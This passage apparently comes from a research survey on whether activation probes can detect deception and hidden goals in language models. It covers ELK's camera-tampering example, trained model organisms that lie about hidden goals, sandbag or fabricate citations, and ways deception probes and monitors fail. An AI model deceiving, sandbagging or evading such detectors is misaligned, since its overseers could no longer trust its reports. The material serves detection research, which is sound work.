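After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights lie in that set and produce a collision is still zero. Each step of gradient descent is an analytic function, which cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, except on a negligible set of weights. The result extends from one pair of prompts to all pairs up to a given length, because the number of such prompts is finite.

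The theorem assumes exact real numbers, so it must fail for long prompts on a computer with finite precision. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber these values, so some must share a vector. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, and the counting argument does not apply to a reader who records the vectors at all positions.

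Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions. They ran 100,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia and code through six models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-position vectors. No pair was within 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. The smallest distance in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was 0.62. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs in each of two models. They again found no collisions, and found none when they stored the weights at lower precision.

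Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the model's weights and one layer's vectors at every position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. With the first token known, it does the same for the second, and so on. For $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, it needs at most $TV$ attempts, and it uses gradients to try the most likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour.

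Independent tests support this. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts in GPT-2 and recovered all of them. Their own method searches among vectors and picks a token only at the end. It recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly with one setting and 97.5 per cent with a longer search and more candidates. Most of its errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together.

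### Why determining a property is not enough

A reader with unlimited resources could recover the text from the activations, and all the activations from the text and weights. Any property of the computation so far is a function of these, whether it is deception, a hidden goal or the number of times the letter "e" has appeared. A test for functional observability that allows every possible function would therefore count all such properties as observable. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is correct but of limited help, because the readout their result guarantees may be very hard to find or compute. SIPIT only returns the prompt, which whoever runs the model usually has already.

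An encrypted message has the same problem. With enough computation, an eavesdropper could decrypt it and learn the sender's plans, so in Shannon's information theory the message carries a great deal of information about them. In practice the eavesdropper may learn nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that the reader can use, $X$ the data and $Y$ the property. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$ is the average loss of the best allowed rule:

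$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the correct answer. *Usable information* is the amount by which seeing the data reduces the loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no data. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information is Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the logistic probes from the first section, usable information is the loss from always predicting the base rate minus the loss of the best probe.

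Suppose two entries of an activation vector are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance, and a property is present whenever their signs match. The entries determine the property completely, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. But a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the entries, can do no better than assign the property a probability of 50 per cent every time, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer multiplies the two entries and writes the product to the residual stream, a linear probe there can predict the property perfectly, and the usable information is 1 bit. Xu and colleagues stress that computation on the data can create usable information, although it cannot increase Shannon's measure.

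Computation can also make information harder to extract, which may explain one of Carmichael's results. As a further control, he trained a small nonlinear network to predict the model's errors from the final layer. In some models, the probe on a middle layer still found a signal that this network missed. If the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds for these models, the final layer must contain that signal in some form, but the small network could not extract it.

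A richer set of rules would lower the loss, but simple rules take less computation, which matters because a monitor may have to run at every token. Xu and colleagues also show that estimates of usable information from a limited number of examples have weaker guarantees when the set of rules is more complex. For safety, a further problem is that a sufficiently powerful readout could recover the prompt from the activations and use a second language model to judge whether the situation invites lying. Such a readout might score well without measuring anything about how the first model processes its own statement.

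The most direct definition of observability for a limited reader comes from robotics. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study transformers that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A *feature* $\xi$ assigns a value to each complete run $\tau$, for example how the robot grips an object. The feature is observable at layer $\ell$ if there is a single function $f_\ell$ in an allowed set $\mathcal{F}$ such that

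$$f_\ell(x_\ell) = \xi(\tau)$$

for every input in a chosen collection, where $x_\ell$ is the average of the layer's vectors over all positions. They restrict $\mathcal{F}$ to linear functions. Since no fitted function is always exactly right, Buurmeijer and colleagues treat its accuracy as graded evidence that the feature is observable.

The definition applies to language models if $\xi$ is a safety-relevant property and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of linear probes. This is functional observability for an observer who can use only linear probes, except that the function can't be derived from known matrices. A researcher has to learn it from labelled examples, and the evidence that it works covers only inputs that resemble those examples.

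### Five premises

The claim at issue is that a developer can observe a model's safety-relevant state from its activations and use that knowledge to steer the model while it runs. It rests on five premises:

1. The information is present in the activations that the developer records.
2. A simple readout extracts it.
3. The readout measures what its label says, including in situations unlike those it was fitted on.
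4. The result is available in time to prevent the harm.
5. Acting on the result changes the model's behaviour as intended.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues nearly settles the first premise for any property that the text and weights already fix, but it cannot do so for properties that depend on tokens not yet sampled. If a model would lie in 30 per cent of its possible continuations, its present activations can at best reveal that percentage.

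Buurmeijer and colleagues note that the way a robot will grip an object may not be recognisable early in a run, and that later interventions can't undo a choice the robot has already carried out. A monitor for a language model likewise needs a period when the harmful action can already be detected from the activations and can still be prevented.

Accuracy alone does not guarantee the last premise. Erramilli (2026) points out in *Mechanistic Tomography* that errors in an estimate matter only so far as they affect the intervention. Errors in directions that the intervention barely touches have little effect, while even a small error along the direction it pushes directly affects the result. In a test system built from two random processes with hidden states, Erramilli compared ten readouts with the same controller. Less accurate readouts gave worse control, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between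 readout error and control error. In a separate test, an intervention brought its target closer to the desired value but also changed another quantity that it should have left alone.

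## What a probe score does and does not identify

The third premise is that a readout measures the property it is labelled with, including in situations unlike those it was fitted on. A high score on new examples shows only that the activations contain something that correlates with the label. If every lie in a dataset is also a reply to a hostile user, a "deception" probe may be detecting hostile users instead, and testing it on more examples of the same kind won't reveal this.

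### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe could do this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the word's vector in ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

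A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network did almost as well on tags that have nothing to do with language. Using selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first.

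*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is too unlike real tagging. A real tagger has to use context because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, so the best possible solution is just to memorise each word's tag.

A control is more informative if it reproduces the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by estimating a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an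 average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

This control works because success varies among states at the same position. If a shortcut always coincides with the property of interest in the data, no control built from those data can separate the two.

### Two readouts that agree on every training example

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the two always coincide. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and chooses actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some of those actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict the picture correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somehow. The owner therefore wants to fit a *reporter*, a readout that uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions such as whether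 the diamond is really there.

The owner can reliably label only situations that people understand, and two different reporters fit those labels. A *direct translator* converts the AI's own representation of the room into an answer. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Where people label correctly, both give the same answers and so have the same training loss. They differ only when the camera fools people, which is when the owner needs the reporter. If some labels are wrong, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the errors.

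Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer that is most probable under its own model of the world. If an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish among agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that are predictable enough to learn, every optimal agent simulates the evaluator.

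The theorem does not establish how often perfect feedback leads to a simulator, and a method that favours simpler solutions, for example, could avoid that outcome. It also assumes that the agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables. It covers only feedback on behaviour, so it does not rule out a solution that uses activations. But fitting a probe is ambiguous in the same way whenever two candidate properties have the same labels on the fitting data.

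Cases where the candidates disagree would help. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a contest for solutions, discusses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

### The ally-and-rival game

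*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to make this ambiguity precise. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter means which bit. The probes take as input the residual stream at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

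Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on ally trials, since those are the trials where the model ought to be honest. On every ally trial, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so fitting a probe for either one uses the same activations and labels and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*, and collecting more ally trials doesn't remove it.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one whose true bit is 0. As a readout of the truth, its AUROC is

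$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials whose true bit is 0, so the same scores give

$$A_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

One of the two scores is higher or they are equal, so these probabilities add up to 1:

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

An ally-fitted probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth therefore also has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, in any model and at any layer. It doesn't determine which of the two properties the probe will track.

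How much a probe relies on the true bit or the prescribed answer may depend on how strongly the activations represent each one. Suppose a toy residual stream has two entries. The first is +1 or −1 for a true bit of 1 or 0, and the second is +3 or −3 for a prescribed answer of 1 or 0. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, fitted on ally trials, where the bit and the answer match, weights the entries 1 to 3, because using the larger entry more keeps the weights small.

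| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Activation | Ally-fitted score, $w = (1, 3)$ | Mixed-fitted score, $w = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

The ally-fitted probe ranks both ally trials correctly and both rival trials backwards, so its truth AUROC on rival trials is 0. The first entry still contains the true bit, and a probe fitted on all four trials with the true bit as the label finds it, because the second entry no longer helps predict the label.

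Jayabahu found the same pattern in a real model. He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 could easily have concluded that training had taught the model to hide or erase the truth.

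The ally-fitted probe tracked the truth at earlier layers. In one run, its AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 to 0.008 at layer 27, so probes fitted to the same labels tracked the truth at some layers and the prescribed answer at others.

This reversal can occur without reward training. When Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B were only instructed to deceive rivals, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.015 and 0.019, and the mixed-fitted probes again scored 1.000. Reward training also doesn't always cause the reversal. A Llama and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

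The mixed-fitted probe may achieve its perfect score by reading a retained copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit. Jayabahu also tried a version where the model must infer the bit by comparing two queue lengths under a stated rule. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived reliably in that version. Mixed fitting also used about 700 examples, compared with 350 for ally fitting, and without a comparison at equal size it's unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the labels.

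The worst problem for monitoring is that mixed fitting requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer cannot get from a model that nobody has caught deceiving. The experiment also does not show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers, or whether aliasing explains the below-chance scores other researchers have reported.

### Refitting a probe for each condition

A researcher comparing prompts or training checkpoints can fit a new probe for each or apply one probe to all of them, and the choice can change the conclusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts about how to treat rivals, without changing its weights. A truth probe fitted on ally trials under one prompt, then applied without refitting to the other 14, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials.

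Under one of the prompts, the frozen and the refitted probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference came from the probes. The model deceived rivals almost equally often under two of the prompts, on 80.3 and 80.5 per cent of trials, but the refitted scores were 0.998 and 0.080. Someone who saw only the refitted scores might think that certain wordings make the model hide the truth.

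Frozen probes can also mislead. Jayabahu took probes fitted on the version that states the bit and applied them unchanged to the version where a model must infer it. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, where refitted probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores.

### When the label is the instruction

Many deception probes come from pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to lie. The label is then which instruction the model received. Jayabahu worked out how often this matches whether the model lied. Let $d_h$ and $d_d$ be the shares of trials on which it lies under the honest and the deceptive instruction. With equal numbers of each, the two labels agree on a share

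$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

of trials. A perfectly obedient model gives $\gamma = 1$, which is perfect aliasing again. Gemma-2-9B, averaged over five wordings of the instructions, lied on 12.1 per cent of trials when told to be honest and 85.0 per cent when told to lie, so $\gamma$ was about 0.865. Only the other 13.5 per cent of trials could show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie.

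In another test, Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't mention the bit, so they contained no lie under either instruction. Probes could still identify the instruction, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test and fitting examples shared episodes, and between 0.66 and 0.95 on new episodes and wordings. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* similarly warns that in any evaluation that prompts a model to deceive, the probe may pick up traces of the prompt.

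### When a false statement is a lie

Better data can separate two labels only if somebody knows the correct label for each example. This is easy for the secret bit but much harder for lying. A model that says something false may be mistaken, and a lie detector should not flag mistakes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a false statement can be labelled a known falsehood only if the model believes the opposite. Strategic deception also requires that the model is trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

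They use "belief" in a practical sense, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. If we see someone take an umbrella and know they want to stay dry, we can infer that they expect rain. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. In ordinary conversation, it also takes few actions other than making statements, so we have little else to check its statements against.

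Some deceptive behaviour may be just a reflex. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but explaining this doesn't require it to have a theory about what predators think. Smith and colleagues compare this to a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. If a deception detector did not flag this model, that might not be an error.

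Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to label. One prompt in MASK, a test of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reassured the President, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. MASK would label the response dishonest, although the model may have been writing a character's lines rather than lying to the user.

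A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make the false claim sincere.

Asking a model what it believes doesn't work if it keeps lying. Researchers then have to find out what it believes in some other context and assume that it holds the same belief in both.

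### Verifying a hidden belief

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a circularity in testing lie detectors. To test a detector on a model with a hidden belief, researchers must first show that the model has the belief it denies. Any method that can show this is itself a kind of lie detector. The test set therefore contains only lies that some method can already expose, and good results on these may not carry over to lies that no existing method can expose.

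Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For three of the families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models, trained to underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

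Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. One is the transcript, as when a tool returns a result and the model then misreports it. Labels based on the transcript are easy to produce and don't depend on which model is under test. But a probe fitted on such cases might only detect a mismatch between the last statement and the earlier text, and a model may not believe everything in its context.

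Another is *neutral elicitation*, asking the same question without the pressure to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a falsehood. This procedure rules out ordinary ignorance, but the hint could have changed the model's belief, as the prompt may have done with Gemini. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own prompted lies, especially those involving role-play.

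The remaining kind is training in which a model could not have done well without learning the fact. Hollinsworth and colleagues used it to compare two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had been trained to pursue it. A probe fitted on other falsehoods separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The transcripts looked alike once the written reasoning was removed, so the probe wasn't relying on the wording.

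Training a model on a belief doesn't guarantee that the belief takes hold. Cooney and colleagues trained models to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then tested the models on tasks that the training had not covered and in which gender matters indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 27B used the trained gender in 60 per cent of cases on average, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78 per cent. These results are hard to explain if the models had learned only to deny knowing the user's gender.

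Even if a model holds a belief, that belief may not be active while the model is denying it. To find cases where it was, Cooney and colleagues kept only denials where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. The model's training had included such reasoning, so the reasoning may not reflect its actual computation. Selecting examples this way also favours detectors that read the reasoning.

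A model's belief may also depend on who it is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. With a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, their probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials to business customers and 2 per cent of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not believe it has the goal.

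The hardest case to interpret is a model that Cooney and colleagues trained to underperform on maths questions in English. On new maths questions, versions of it reasoned about underperforming 94 per cent of the time. Yet when Hollinsworth and colleagues asked one version about this goal, their probe barely separated its false denials from honest ones (AUROC 0.63). Either the probe missed real lies, or the model did not represent those denials as false.

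Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the second explanation. They cross-checked the result with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Neither piece of evidence is decisive, because an oracle is another readout that needs validating, and the added example puts evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the denial more like the falsehoods they trained the probe on.

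## Deception in prompted and trained models

In early 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that linear probes detected prompted lies in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Later studies found much lower scores on other kinds of lie, then recovered part of the loss with new training data and a new way of questioning the model.

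The researchers trained the original probe on true scientific facts, each paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, which served as the label. They fitted a logistic regression to one layer's activations as the model processed each fact. To score a new response, they averaged the probe's output over the response's tokens. Because the training data contained no lies, the method could work only if real lies produce activations similar to those that follow an instruction to be dishonest.

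They also set a threshold that about 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses should exceed. At that threshold, the probe reportedly caught 96 per cent of the deceptive responses in a role-play test. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The paper describes setting the threshold so that 1 per cent of harmless responses have an average score above it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of tokens scored above it. With the method as described, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

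Pooling can put the threshold too low. Suppose 95 harmless responses have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and another 5 have 10 high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens are 50 of 19,050, about 0.3 per cent, so the pooled threshold falls among the low scores. The probe then flags all five short responses, for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent instead of 1.

The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could alter the detection rate a lot.

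### Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, November 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes four of the benchmark's settings. In one, the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. In another, a model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it. The other two use harmful contexts, such as a request for help with a bioweapon. In one of these, the model answers a multiple-choice question differently than it does in harmless contexts, and in the other it denies knowing how to do something that it does know how to do.

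Cooney and colleagues report that the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a detector based on output probabilities both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. Moustafa and colleagues report that one probe had an AUROC of only 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B for denials of hazardous knowledge, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

Some of these failures may come from wrong labels, since a model can be marked as lying when it switches to the right answer if the answer key is wrong. The multiple-choice questions come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues checked its answer key with a model that does not refuse harmful questions, and estimated that roughly a third of the questions may be mislabelled. In the Llama 3.3 70B part of the benchmark, answers from the same kind of check differed from the key on 13 per cent of the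 examples marked honest and 34 per cent of those marked as lies.

Llama 3.3 70B is also a questionable choice for studying hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model about four behaviours that it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations. It reported having them on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the questions, compared with 0 to 2.5 per cent for two newer Qwen models. A model with so little information about its own behaviour may not represent its false statements about that behaviour as false, so a low probe score on such a model is hard to interpret.

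### Trained lies with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues published their own test in June 2026, using 13 model organisms built from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Between them, the organisms had seven hidden behaviours, including inventing citations about AI safety, uncritically praising Anthropic researchers' work, and making deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English.

To make a model organism, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's answers under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 edit them lightly for consistency, and then fine-tuned the model on the edited answers without the prompt. They checked the hidden beliefs through the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, as the previous section described.

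The test questions asked each organism directly about its hidden behaviour, which it lied about, or about some behaviour it did not have. For example, a model that secretly assumed the user was a woman had to say whether it knew the user's gender, and also whether it knew their hair colour. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The Goldowsky-Dill probe, refitted for each organism.
- *Did-You-Lie*, a new probe. It adds the question "did you lie in the last message?" and takes its reading at the token where the model answers yes or no. Its training data consist of honest and false answers about which country a city is in. In some of the false cases the model then confesses, and in others it keeps lying.
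- A method from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the statement. A logistic classifier then uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the organism's reasoning and answer but not its system prompt, and rates how likely it is that the organism lied.

For comparison, they collected about 5,000 prompted lies and honest answers to trivia questions, using 64 prompts to cause lies and 64 to encourage honesty. The table gives the medians for the three detectors that do not use the reasoning.

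| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie and Goldowsky-Dill probes separate trained lies from honest answers equally well, each with a median AUROC of 0.75, but their balanced accuracies are far apart. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Did-You-Lie comes close to that, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe falls well short, so much of its failure is probably due to a threshold that no longer fits. Cooney and colleagues had set all three probes' thresholds on ordinary chat.

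The drop might come from training or from the kind of lie. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt for the gender secret, without fine-tuning it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy was again at chance (0.50), with an AUROC of 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. So fine-tuning seems to have hurt Did-You-Lie, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe couldn't detect this kind of lie even when a prompt caused it. The difference between prompted and trained lies therefore explains only part of the results in the table.

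### Why the judge did better

The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82, the highest of the four. This score is partly an artefact, because the judge read the same reasoning that Cooney and colleagues had used to select the lies.

Suppose a model lies 100 times and reveals its belief in its reasoning in 60 of those cases. A judge that catches exactly those 60 lies has a detection rate of 60 per cent. If the researchers discard the other 40 lies because they can't verify what the model believed, the judge's detection rate rises to 100 per cent only because the test no longer includes the lies it misses.

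The organisms' training made this easier still, because their original system prompts told them to reason openly about the secret. A model under pressure to keep signs of deception out of its reasoning might not reason so openly. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out separate reasoning, the judge scored 0.53 and the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.84.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a lie detector as one auditing tool among several and using it to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95 per cent probability". They conclude that current detectors are nowhere near good enough to support such claims, and the results support this conclusion. The model organisms may even be too easy a test, because fine-tuning on answers to a prompt probably produces something close to prompted lying, and nobody trained these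 models to evade the detectors.

### Obedience mistaken for honesty

A probe fitted on prompted lies may pick up other effects of the prompt, such as the role the model is playing or whether it is following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for this problem. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as a helpful assistant and half in one of 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

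Von Klinski and colleagues found that most of the probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an average AUROC of 0.862, and the researchers' version of Did-You-Lie had 0.901. But the false answers could be identified from the prompt alone, so the researchers also placed the true answers after the role prompts, which gave true and false answers the same context. The two AUROCs then fell to 0.438 and 0.328, both worse than guessing.

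Another of their tests suggests a reason. The model is given a simple sum, such as 7 + 6, and told to answer in square brackets. The test compares a correct answer that breaks this instruction, "(13)", with a wrong answer that follows it, "[11]". Both probes mostly gave the correct answer the higher lie score (AUROC 0.170 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe and 0.141 for Did-You-Lie). In ordinary training data, an assistant model that lies is usually also departing from what its training rewards, and the probes had apparently learned to detect that departure.

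The role-play scores are harder to interpret than the scores on the sums. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, because a user gets the same false information either way. Smith and colleagues take a stricter view, under which a model playing a flat-earther may not be lying. In that case, a probe that follows the character's beliefs might correctly indicate whether the model is sincere, even though it would be wrong about the facts.

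### A larger dataset and a second question

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (March 2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argued that the data were too narrow and that testing whether probes generalise would take much larger and more varied datasets. The team also noted that a linear probe can extract only what a model represents linearly, and that any probe can pick out the wrong representation.

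In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues, from the same organisation, released a dataset called FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"). It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with at most 8,000 from each. Nearly all the labels are based on the transcript alone, and the models under test wrote almost none of the text. The researchers balanced true and false cases, controlled for length, and estimated that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong.

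The most flexible readout tested, the *axial probe*, is a small transformer. It takes activations at six layers for every token of the last exchange, and alternates between combining information across tokens and across layers. On the Qwen model used for the hidden-goal tests, it has 7.6 million weights, compared with about 31,000 for a set of six ordinary linear probes.

They also changed what the probe reads. After the statement in question, they add "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." If $s$ is the probe's score for a transcript $x$ that ends with a given reply, the *contrast score* is

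$$c(x) = s(x, \text{“Yes.”}) - s(x, \text{“No.”})$$

If the earlier statement was a lie, "Yes." is another lie and "No." is an honest admission, so $c$ should be high. If the earlier statement was honest, "Yes." is honest and "No." is a lie, so $c$ should be low.

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions share. Suppose a probe adds 4 to the score when the final reply is false and 3 whenever the subject is politics. After an honest political answer, "Yes." scores 3 and "No." scores 7, so the contrast is 3 − 7, or −4. After a political lie, the scores are reversed and the contrast is +4. The contrasts are the same on any other subject, so the spurious 3 doesn't affect them.

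About three quarters of the FIBS transcripts end with a follow-up exchange of this kind. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or dishonest, and the transcripts include every combination so that the word "Yes" is not by itself a sign of lying.

### Hidden goals

The axial probe achieved the AUROC of 0.995 mentioned in the previous section when distinguishing between two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, although only one of them had such a goal. With a threshold set on the probe's training distribution, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

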